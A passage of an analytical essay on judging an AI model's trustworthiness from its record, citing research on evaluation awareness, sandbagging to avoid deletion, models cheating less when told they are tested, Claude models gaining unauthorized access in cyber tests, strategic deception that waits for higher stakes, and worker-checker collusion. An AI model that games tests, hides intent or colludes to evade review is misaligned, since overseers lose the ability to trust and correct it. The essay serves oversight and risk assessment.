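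In a related experiment, the same team used conversations from many fields and changed only what they rewarded. Rewarding good conduct significantly improved results on 7 of 10 representative tests, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations improved none. The kind of conduct rewarded therefore made the difference, rather than the subject matter.

Other attempts to make good conduct carry over between tasks have failed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one copy of a smaller model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose to behave well, and another copy on documents about systems that chose to behave badly. Both copies then went through reasoning training. The first copy gave better answers on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. But the two were about equally good on five of seven chat tests, and on agent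 tasks they did no better or worse, on average, than a copy trained on neither set.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was similarly pessimistic in December 2026, seven months after his colleagues published their success with ethical advice. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

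The two views are compatible if the spread of conduct depends on what a model learns. Kutasov's team also had some success with documents. Training on texts about Claude's principles, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent, and the benefits survived later training. OpenAI used a different model and fictional scenarios that another group had written, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. In Kutasov's own results, training on dilemmas like the test did not carry over. *Teaching Claude Why* is good evidence that a developer can find training that carries over, but it does not show that training usually does.

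New tests also keep revealing new faults. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in leading models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Comparing models across many tasks

Researchers can compare existing models across many tasks, rather than retrain one, to see whether those that behave well on one task also behave well on others. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behavior, such as flattery, protecting privacy and accepting correction. The average correlation between two kinds of behavior was .54. A single factor accounted for 60.2 percent of the variation, and they compare this factor to the general factor in human intelligence tests. The exception was self-preservation, which tended slightly in the opposite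 direction from the rest.

About half of the variation in the general factor was associated with differences in capability, so the finding is weaker support for judging a model's character as a whole than it appears. Some developers may also train their models harder for good behavior of every kind. Good conduct on two tasks would then be correlated because the developer worked on both, and it might not extend to a third task that the developer had neglected.

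Jagadeesh and colleagues found a much weaker pattern when they compared OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on a wide range of alignment tests. The average correlation between tests was .107, higher than chance would produce but almost useless for predicting one result from another. Two differences between the studies could explain part of the gap. Petrova and Burden compared models from nine companies, which gave them a wider range of good and bad behavior. They also used one AI judge to score every scenario, so any bias in that judge would push all the scores in the same direction. The OpenAI tests came from many researchers and used many grading methods. A pump maker's tasks differ from one another at least as much as those tests do, so I expect the lower correlation to be closer to what the manager would find.

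Models do have other kinds of consistent habits. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analyzed 27,803 records of real work by 80 models on 12 kinds of task. They found 179 features of behavior that were stable when the same model repeated the same kind of task. Of these, 118 were also consistent across tasks, with an average correlation of at least .30, a standard borrowed from the old dispute in psychology. For example, some models state a plan at almost every step, and others rarely do. But these features describe a model's working style, which is not a reason to infer that it is honest.

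*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) comes a little closer to conduct by measuring how well 14 models worked out what a user wanted. The models' rankings on different tasks agreed fairly well, at .62 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). But *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found no significant additional link between scores on two agent safety benchmarks and how well models resist attempts to make them break their rules. Tests described as measuring safety may therefore measure different things.

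All of these figures compare models with one another, but the manager has only one model. If every model on the market behaved ten times worse with money than with manuals, their rankings on the two tasks could still agree perfectly, and even the best model could steal from her. In Petrova and Burden's results, Mistral Large 3 scored 3.84 out of 5 for accepting human oversight but only 2.39 for not manipulating people. A correlation helps her choose which model to buy, but she needs to know how often that model misbehaves on a particular task before deciding whether to let it do that task.

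### From task A to task B

Suppose that of every 100 models she might have bought, 85 behave well everywhere, 5 misbehave everywhere, 5 misbehave only with manuals and 5 only with payments. Before she has seen any of her model's work, the chance that it would misbehave with payments is 10 percent.

If the model has a long, clean record with manuals, she can rule out the 10 models that misbehave there. Of the remaining 90, 5 would misbehave with payments, so the chance that hers would falls from 10 percent to 5.6 percent. If she catches the model misbehaving with manuals, only those 10 models remain, and half of them would also misbehave with payments, so the chance rises to 50 percent. She learns far more from bad conduct than from good conduct because most models behave well with manuals and a clean record rules out few of them.

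The inference from one task to another depends on how many models misbehave everywhere. If only 1 in 100 did so, with 9 misbehaving only with manuals and 9 only with payments, then a model would have a 10 percent chance of misbehaving with payments whether or not it had misbehaved with manuals. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that general misconduct is more common than that, at least among models that have learned to do something plainly wrong. The recipe and coding experiments suggest that misconduct confined to one setting is also common enough to worry about. Nobody knows the real proportions for the models that companies sell.

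If the model seems to have deceived the manager in a manual, she should first ask whether there is an innocent explanation, such as a confusing instruction. If the deception was deliberate, she should trust the model less with everything, including code review. A clean record with manuals should make her only slightly more confident about payments, and she can't count 3,000 manuals as harmless payment jobs.

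Records from similar tasks deserve more weight, but it isn't obvious which similarities count. A person would see writing a script that fills in weekly reports and writing one that pays suppliers as different jobs because one involves money, but a model's conduct may depend more on the tools, the layout of the instructions or whether it is acting alone. If so, her scripts are better evidence about the payment system than her manuals, though still not enough to justify replacing the accountant. A new version of the model may have had different training, so the previous version's record deserves even less weight.

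The most direct evidence would come from the payment work itself. She could give the model a copy of the payment system with imaginary employees and suppliers, let it run for a month, and look for anything odd. She would probably learn more about how it would handle the payroll from a few hundred of these jobs than from all her manuals, unless the model behaved well because it suspected a test.

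## What a good record shows when a model may be deceptive

Suppose the manager runs her month-long trial and finds nothing wrong. If she doubted only the model's skill with accounts, the result should reassure her. But it should reassure her less if she suspected that the model might steal. A careless thief would probably have taken something, but a careful one that guessed the employees were imaginary would have paid them all correctly.

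### How people read a record

People give more weight to successes when they judge skill and to lapses when they judge honesty. The psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed an explanation in 1979, and *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) applied it to trust. People assume that a skilled person may perform well or badly depending on effort and circumstances, while an unskilled person can't perform well at all, so they take one success as proof of competence and don't take one failure as disproof. They also assume that an honest person will never act dishonestly, while a dishonest person will do whatever the incentives favor, so they take one dishonest act as a sign of low integrity and give little weight to one honest act.

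Kim and colleagues illustrate the rule for skill with a baseball player who hits one home run and keeps his reputation as a hitter even if he strikes out afterward.

*You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* found that people expect a moderately moral person to behave badly now and then. A manager who considers her model fairly honest might therefore dismiss a lie that would shock her if it came from a model she considered scrupulous.

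### The same tax error, explained in two ways

Kim and colleagues asked 200 business students to imagine that they were hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that, according to her references, she had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In some versions she had supposedly not known the tax rules, and in others she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. The students rated her out of 7:

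| Accusation | Her response | Competence | Integrity | Likelihood of hiring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Ignorance | Denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Intent | Apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Intent | Denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 |

When an applicant admitted filing an incorrect tax return out of ignorance, students rated her integrity about the same as a separate group did before hearing any accusation. When she admitted filing the same return incorrectly on purpose, her rating was roughly half that. Students also thought she was more competent if she had cheated deliberately than if she had been ignorant, so in this study doubts about her honesty didn't spread to her skill.

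In a second study, 444 students also learned whether the state accountancy board had found her guilty. When the board had found that she understated the gains on purpose, students who had heard her deny it rated her integrity about the same as those who had heard her confess (2.72 against 2.63), but they said they were less likely to hire her (2.82 against 4.07). Kim and colleagues worry that people punish false denials too lightly to discourage them.

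The students were judging a stranger on video, so the exact figures wouldn't apply to a pump maker. But like them, the manager would have to decide between error and intent if a translated manual left out the warning about the high-pressure valve. She shouldn't rely on the model's own explanation to decide, because a language model can write an apology as easily as a denial. A model that intended harm would also have good reason to choose a harm that looked like a mistake.

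### When the habit is right

A dishonest act is strong evidence of bad character only if people of good character rarely do the same thing. Forging a signature is strong evidence for this reason, but falsely claiming to have read the terms and conditions is not, because many honest people have done it. Honest models often make false statements by mistake, so one false statement is weak evidence of dishonesty unless something shows that the model knew the statement was false.

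The rule for competence has exceptions too. A model may answer an exam question correctly because it saw the answer in training. Failure is even weaker evidence when the model might not have been trying. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out the right answers to a test but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. So if the manager relies on her model being unable to do something, she should know how hard it was trying when it failed.

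For both skill and honesty, what matters is how much likelier an act is from one kind of party than from the other. Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a number. If the manager suspects that her model is a cheat, then

*odds after the act = odds before it × (chance that a cheat would act this way ÷ chance that an honest model would)*

### A suspicion of 5 percent

Suppose she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that her model is a cheat, meaning that it would do harm whenever harm paid. She watches it do 100 tasks and it acts honestly every time. An honest model would always do so. How much she learns depends on how a cheat behaves when somebody is watching:

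| How often a cheat acts honestly on a watched task | Chance that a cheat gets through 100 tasks | Chance that her model is a cheat, after 100 honest acts |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Always, because it recognizes every test | 100% | 5% |

In the first row, she has good reason to relax. In the second, she has learned almost nothing and would need about 2,000 honest acts to bring her suspicion down to 0.7 percent. In the third, no number of honest acts would lower it.

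The calculation also assumes that the 100 acts are independent. If the model decides once, at the start of a manual, to behave well throughout, then 100 honest pages count as only one honest act.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model is deceptive, and then she catches it doing something that looks dishonest. If such an act is 20 times as likely to come from a deceptive model as from an honest model that has made a mistake, her estimate should rise to about 51 percent. If deceptive models act honestly on 98 percent of watched tasks, it would take about 150 honest acts to bring her estimate back to 5 percent. If they act honestly on 99.9 percent, it would take about 3,000.

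So the habit Reeder and Brewer described is right in this case, but only because of the figure of 20. If an honest model did the same thing half as often as a cheating model, suspicion would rise from 5 percent to only 9.5 percent.

The manager doesn't know which row of the table applies to her model. Suppose half of all cheats slip up on 2 percent of watched tasks and the other half recognize every test. A long clean record would then lower her suspicion toward 2.6 percent but never below it. The record rules out the careless cheats, so if her model is a cheat after 1,000 honest tasks, it is almost certainly one that recognizes tests.

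### Counting the opportunities

An honest act is weak evidence that a model is trustworthy if the model had no opportunity to act otherwise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but such a low rate is little reassurance if few of those transcripts gave the model an opportunity to do something similar.

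But in most of those transcripts, the model had no such opportunity. Anthropic had found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

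These figures come from different models and tests, so they don't measure a single rate. They do show how easily a company can make a record look better by including tasks where nothing could have gone wrong. Most of the pump maker's 3,000 manuals may be tasks of that kind.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", and gave the incidents as the reason for its greater uncertainty. A few bad acts thus outweighed an enormous number of harmless ones, as they should if honest and deceptive models would both usually act harmlessly.

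The bad acts may have had an innocent explanation. In the four incidents Anthropic reviewed, Claude's instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access. A model that believed this might have thought it wasn't attacking anyone.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, looked into this explanation for the AISI case by recreating the test. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, but it gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing around it is real. That seems right, because a model that talks itself into believing this is still dangerous.

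### Who gets the credit for good conduct

In an experiment the psychologist Lloyd Strickland published in 1958, supervisors had to watch one of two workers much more closely than the other, though both did equally well. When the supervisors could later choose whom to watch, they mostly kept watching the worker they had watched more closely before, because they trusted him less.

The supervisors were half right. The first worker's good results were poor evidence of his character, since a lazy worker might also have worked hard while they watched. The second worker had more chance to slack off and didn't, so he had earned a little extra trust. But the first worker had done nothing to deserve less trust than he started with, and by watching him, the supervisors kept him from ever earning more.

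The accountant's reviews at the pump maker have the drawback that Schoorman, Mayer and Davis warned about, because the manager attributes the model's good conduct to the reviews rather than to the model. She could learn more from checks that the model doesn't know about. If she announces that an accountant will review one payment in ten, she may deter theft, but she can't tell whether the model is honest or merely deterred. If she instead secretly reviews every payment before the money goes out, she gives up the deterrence but learns what the model does when it thinks nobody is looking. This works only while the model doesn't suspect a review. It might read about the review in the company's files, or assume that no sensible company would leave a payroll unwatched.

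Researchers have the same trouble explaining why models' behavior improves. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have detected that they were being tested.

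### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is now common in leading models. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, this awareness influenced a choice in 43 percent of transcripts, according to the company's system card, as cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

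High awareness of tests doesn't by itself mean that a model cheats outside them. Many drivers notice a speed camera and don't change their speed. cheema wants developers to measure how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test, and criticizes Anthropic for reporting neither the size nor the direction of that change for Mythos 5.2.

It also matters whether the model can tell tests from real work. If it also suspected a test in 96 percent of its real jobs, its suspicion wouldn't help it choose when to misbehave. It might even behave better in those jobs because it thought it was being tested. Suspicion makes the record less reliable only to the extent that it is stronger in tests than in real work.

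A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect can be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time on a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 percent to 53 percent. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the task was obviously artificial.

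If those rates held for the manager's model, she would have a 48 percent chance of seeing no cheating in ten trials labeled as tests, but less than a 2 percent chance in ten unlabeled trials. The labeled trials would therefore be a poor guide to how the model would behave on an unlabeled job.

Good test results are harder to interpret than they used to be. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for sabotage of safety research by four leading models and confirmed no instances. This is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on whether a model inclined to sabotage would have done so in the same tests. Apollo Research (2026) expects that to become harder to judge, because more capable models should be better at hiding their awareness that they are being tested.

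### An adviser who waits for a bigger prize

A model can build a misleading record even if it never recognizes a test. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener can judge the adviser only by how earlier advice turned out, and the stakes vary from one occasion to the next. An enemy who lied about something trivial would gain little and lose credibility, so it does better to give good advice when little is at stake and deceive the listener when much is.

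In June 1944, Juan Pujol, a double agent whom the British called Garbo, sent Germany a genuine warning of the Normandy landings, but it arrived too late to be much use. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Germany kept large forces there for an attack that never came.

The enemy's choice comes down to simple arithmetic. Let *s* be what it could gain by cheating on the present task, and *S* what it could gain on a bigger one. If *q* is the chance that good conduct now will get it the bigger task, it waits whenever

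*q × S > s*

Suppose a model could steal $100 through a script now, or wait for a chance to steal $1 million through the payroll. It would leave the $100 alone if it had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of working on the payroll later. Nearly any model that wanted to steal large sums would therefore write honest scripts.

If every cheat would wait in this way, 3,000 faultless manuals would leave the manager's 5 percent suspicion at 5 percent. Disguising the tests doesn't solve this, because the model only has to notice that a task offers little to gain. The manager learns how the model would handle the payroll only from tasks where a cheat would appear to gain about as much.

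In Sobel's theory, even an enemy does useful work as long as it has a reputation to protect, and he used the theory to justify long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The manager can therefore expect good manuals from her model whether it is honest or waiting for a better chance to deceive her. The model's record on manuals is good evidence about the next manual but poor evidence about the first payroll, even if the model has exactly the same aims in both tasks. She should be more careful if the model learns that the company will replace it on Friday, because it would then have no later opportunity to wait for.

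A traditional answer is to increase the stakes gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyzes a game of repeated advice and finds that the stakes grow over time when the potential conflict of interest is large. Small increases can lead a dishonest model to steal early, while the stakes are low. Suppose such a model could steal $1,000 now, or behave and have a 40 percent chance of controlling $2,000 later. Waiting is worth $800 on average, so the model would take the $1,000, and the company would learn that it steals after losing only that amount. If the later sum were $1 million instead of $2,000, waiting would be worth $400,000, and the model would behave until it controlled the $1 million.

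The method requires the company to accept losing some money along the way. A dishonest model that reaches the last step without being caught also has no further promotion to wait for. Finally, the method works only if small opportunities to steal appeal to the model. A model that wanted to make copies of itself, for example, might have no use for $1,000 and would pass every step of a test for theft.

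### Evidence that doesn't come from conduct

A careful deceptive model can imitate good conduct, so the manager would like evidence that is harder to fake, which interpretability research may supply. If she saw a finding about the model's internal activity that was four times as likely for an honest model as for a deceptive one, her estimate of the chance that the model is deceptive would fall from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. If deceptive models act honestly on 99.9 percent of watched tasks, she would need about 1,400 clean tasks to lower her estimate by the same amount.

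Such evidence can help answer the question that divided Kim and colleagues' students, whether someone made a mistake or acted deliberately. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it recognized at the time that these actions were transgressive. Someone who saw only the actions could have thought they were mistakes.

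A tool that reliably detected when a model thinks it is being tested could also help the manager decide which parts of a record to count. An evaluator could then give more weight to honest acts that the model performed while it took the situation for real. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could separate test prompts from real ones. Reading what the model writes isn't enough. IAPS cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 percent of evaluations but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

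Researchers can check these methods by giving a model a hidden goal and seeing whether colleagues find it. Taylor, an AISI researcher giving a personal view, thinks researchers can usually find such a goal today if the model is aware of it, but warns that oversight may become much harder as models improve. A goal that a model picked up by accident might also be harder to find than a planted one, since nobody would know there was anything to look for.

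Training history is also evidence, because a developer that knows what it rewarded has some idea of which bad habits the model could have learned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws on the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, the training its current models received, and its tests of those models. None of this evidence rules out hidden misalignment by itself, but on the basis of all of it, Anthropic calls severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior "very unlikely".

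For severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, the report makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. This kind of misalignment matters most to someone who trusts a model with some tasks and not others. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some of this context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Several of the arguments also depend on how earlier or current models behaved in tests, so they aren't fully independent of the record they are supposed to support.

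The pump maker can't examine the model's internal activity or its training data and has to take the developer's word for both. Outside reviewers can help, but they may not see much more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. They assessed the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed none. A customer who relies on this sort of evidence is partly trusting the developer instead of the model, and the developer at least has a reputation to lose.

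### Results that anyone can check

For some tasks, the manager doesn't need evidence about the model's aims because she can verify the result. A customer can test whether a key opens the door without knowing whether the locksmith is honest, but his honesty matters if she is worried that he kept a copy. So the manager has to verify everything the work could affect, as well as the result she asked for.

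What a good record shows also depends on what can be verified. In an experiment in *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020), experts made announcements to investors, who could detect some lies afterward, while other lies remained deniable. When experts had reputations to protect, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. A clean record in such a market mainly shows that an expert has avoided detectable lies.

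A translator can weaken a warning in the high-pressure valve's safety instructions by choosing a slightly milder word. Two honest experts might disagree about whether the word was right, so deliberate harm would be easy to deny. Harm is harder to deny in ordinary payments, because a short program can compare each account number with the form the employee signed, and each amount with the contract and the hours worked. The company can then hold back any payment that doesn't match, without having to find out why.

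This could reverse one of the manager's earlier decisions. She刚 refused to let the model do the payment work because, even with a check, it cost slightly more than it was worth. If a comparison program missed only 1 harmful act in 1,000 and still cost $4, the expected cost per job would fall from $204 to $5. She could then let the model handle the payments without trusting it any more than before, as long as it couldn't alter the program or the signed forms and did nothing in the payment system that the program didn't cover.

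Code review is much harder to verify. The reviewer usually reports that the code contains nothing harmful, and the company has no signed form to check that against. If somebody finds a harmful line six months later, the approval won't show whether the reviewer missed it or deliberately let it through.

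## When the checker and the worker fail together

A model may approve a copy's harmful code because the two share a blind spot and miss the harm. They learned the same things, so whatever misled the copy that wrote the code will probably mislead the one that reviews it. The reviewer may instead be lenient, able to spot such harm in other people's code but judging code that resembles its own less strictly. Or it may collude, recognizing the harm but approving the code because it has the same goal as the other copy. Any of these would break the manager's assumption that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the worker's.

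### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Let *p* be the probability that a script is harmful, and *m* the share of harmful scripts that an independent checker would miss. Suppose that a share *s* of the harm has a cause that also silences the checker, so the checker misses all of that share and the usual *m* of the rest. The probability that a script is harmful and gets through is then

*p × [(1 − s) × m + s]*

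If 1 percent of scripts are harmful and an independent checker misses 10 percent of those, the result depends heavily on *s*:

| Share of harm with a shared cause (*s*) | Harmful scripts that get through |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 0.19% |
| 0.25 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 1.00% |

A better checker helps much less when it tends to fail on the same cases as the worker. If *s* is zero, cutting the miss rate from 10 percent to 1 percent cuts undetected harm by nine tenths. If *s* is 0.5, the same improvement lowers undetected harm only from 0.55 percent to 0.505 percent. Adding checkers with the same weakness is no better, because they all miss the same half of the harm. Separation of duties has the same limit when one cause can mislead both employees.

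The $4 check on routine code, which has a 20 percent miss rate, would no longer be worthwhile if half the harm came from a cause shared by the worker and the checker. The same formula applies whether that cause is a blind spot, leniency or collusion, but the remedies differ.

### Shared blind spots

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system accepts the answer that most versions give. With three versions, two good ones should outvote a faulty one. *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one, although Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper.

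Multiversion programming depends on programs written by different people failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with 27 versions of one program from two universities. Each version was extremely reliable on its own, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected, according to Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and its designers published a reply accusing them of making inaccurate statements about it.

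Programmers who never meet can make the same mistake because they are solving the same problem. If a specification for payroll software doesn't mention employees who leave mid-month, several programmers may write code that overpays those employees in the same way.

Companies train their language models on much of the same text, so the models have more in common than a specification. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. On the other set, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

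A different company name is not always good evidence of a different model. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for how often two accurate models would agree by chance. They compared each model with others of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If a company replaces both its worker and its checker with better models, *m* may therefore fall while *s* rises.

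These studies used older models, but more recent ones also make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. On 51 of 1,000 items in the main test, all nine were wrong, when independent judges would have produced less than one such item. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, *ρ*, into the number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth:

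*effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]*

The nine judges' errors had a correlation of .391, so the panel was worth only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges like these could not have raised that number above about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. Human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes by the same measure, so people also share mistakes, but considerably fewer.

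### Whether a different developer helps

The obvious remedy is to buy the reviewer from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than the manager hopes. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

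*p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]*

If a worker and a checker each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same 1 percent. Gorbett and colleagues read 15 models' verdicts from the models' internal activity and found that errors had an average correlation of .36 within model families and .26 between them. The worker and checker would both accept 4.2 percent of false claims at the first correlation and 3.3 percent at the second. Using a checker from a different family would remove about a fifth of the shared errors in this example, but most of the excess over 1 percent would remain.

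In the study itself, the benefit of mixing families was smaller still. Same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, and mixed pairs 8.9 percent. With a second way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 percent against 8.4. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so which two models a company chooses matters far more than whether they belong to the same family. The models also judged fixed claims rather than each other's work, where their errors might be more correlated.

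The manager can look for some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one had to be true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. But if they both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers look like confident agreement on the truth, so a clean result doesn't prove that they share no blind spots.

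Some direct evidence suggests that adding a model from a second developer helps when reviewing code and documents. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts for presentations, all written by one model. Two reviews by that model, each in a new session, found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by another company's leading model found 56.7 percent. The study was small, and two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the outside model may have been the better reviewer. A weaker outside model was no better than the original one.

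That last result suggests a drawback to choosing a reviewer only for its difference from the worker. A less capable reviewer may share fewer of the worker's mistakes but miss more of them because they are too subtle for it to catch. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that the blind spot was largest when a cheap checker reviewed a capable worker, and that a better checker removed the blind spot but also the savings.

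Companies can also choose models by measuring how different they are, instead of relying on brand names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models constructed their answers to ordinary chat prompts. Groups of five chosen for this difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups, which is useful but leaves most of the errors in place.

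### Leniency toward similar work

Models rate their own work generously, as a teacher might give her own daughter's essay a higher mark even when she knows what is wrong with it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question. Every model favored its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The researchers had not told the models who wrote each answer. When they did, the bias weakened slightly, so hiding the author's name from a model reviewer would probably not make it stricter.

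Clear standards don't remove the problem either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether pieces of work met specific requirements that a computer could check. When work failed a requirement, some models were more than 50 percent more likely to pass it if it was their own. On a coding test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. It judged about 97 percent of all items correctly, so such mistakes were uncommon, but they were concentrated in its own work, which is what the pump maker wants a copy to review.

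A model can pass its own faulty code without favoring it. If it misread the problem when it wrote the code, it may misread it again when it reviews the code, and it would then pass the code because it fits the misreading. Such repeated errors could explain some or even most of GPT-5's results. The same is true of a result from Goel and colleagues, whose judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for how accurate those models were.

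Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated a judge's preference for its own work from its uncertainty about hard questions. They took questions that a judge had answered badly and asked it to compare its answer with a better one. Then they replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge was favoring its own work, its preference for the bad answer should have weakened after the swap, but mostly it didn't. Uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and the judge's preference for its own work accounted for the rest.

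Roytburg's team tested older models than Ansari's, and the remaining bias was substantial for some of them. But the result suggests that the manager should worry more about faults her reviewer can't detect than about favoritism. She could check this with a similar test, in which a programmer puts the same fault into a script by the model and one by a colleague, then asks for a review of each. If the reviewer misses the fault in both scripts, it has a blind spot. If it misses the fault only in the model's script, it is being lenient, or the model's style is hiding the fault.

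### Collusion

Collusion, unlike a blind spot or leniency, requires the reviewer to want something bad to happen. Economists have studied it mostly among people, starting with Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), which argued that coalitions inside an organization can greatly reduce both supervision and honest reporting. In his theory, a principal, such as a company's owner, hires a worker and a supervisor who reports on the worker. If the supervisor finds something the worker would like to hide, both can gain by hiding it, as long as the worker rewards the supervisor enough.

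*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found from a payment to stop looking. In the second case, the supervisor can truthfully say she saw nothing wrong.

The usual solution in this theory is for the company to outbid the worker. Suppose that hiding a fault is worth $1,000 to him. If the company pays the supervisor more than $1,000 for reporting it, he can't gain by bribing her to stay silent. Keeping a deal secret is also risky, and if that halves the deal's value, a reward of just over $500 is enough. Companies can deter collusion by paying for evidence or by making secret deals harder, for instance by moving supervisors before they get to know the workers well. Both methods cost money, and a supervisor who moves every six months never learns the work properly.

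### Auditors in Gujarat

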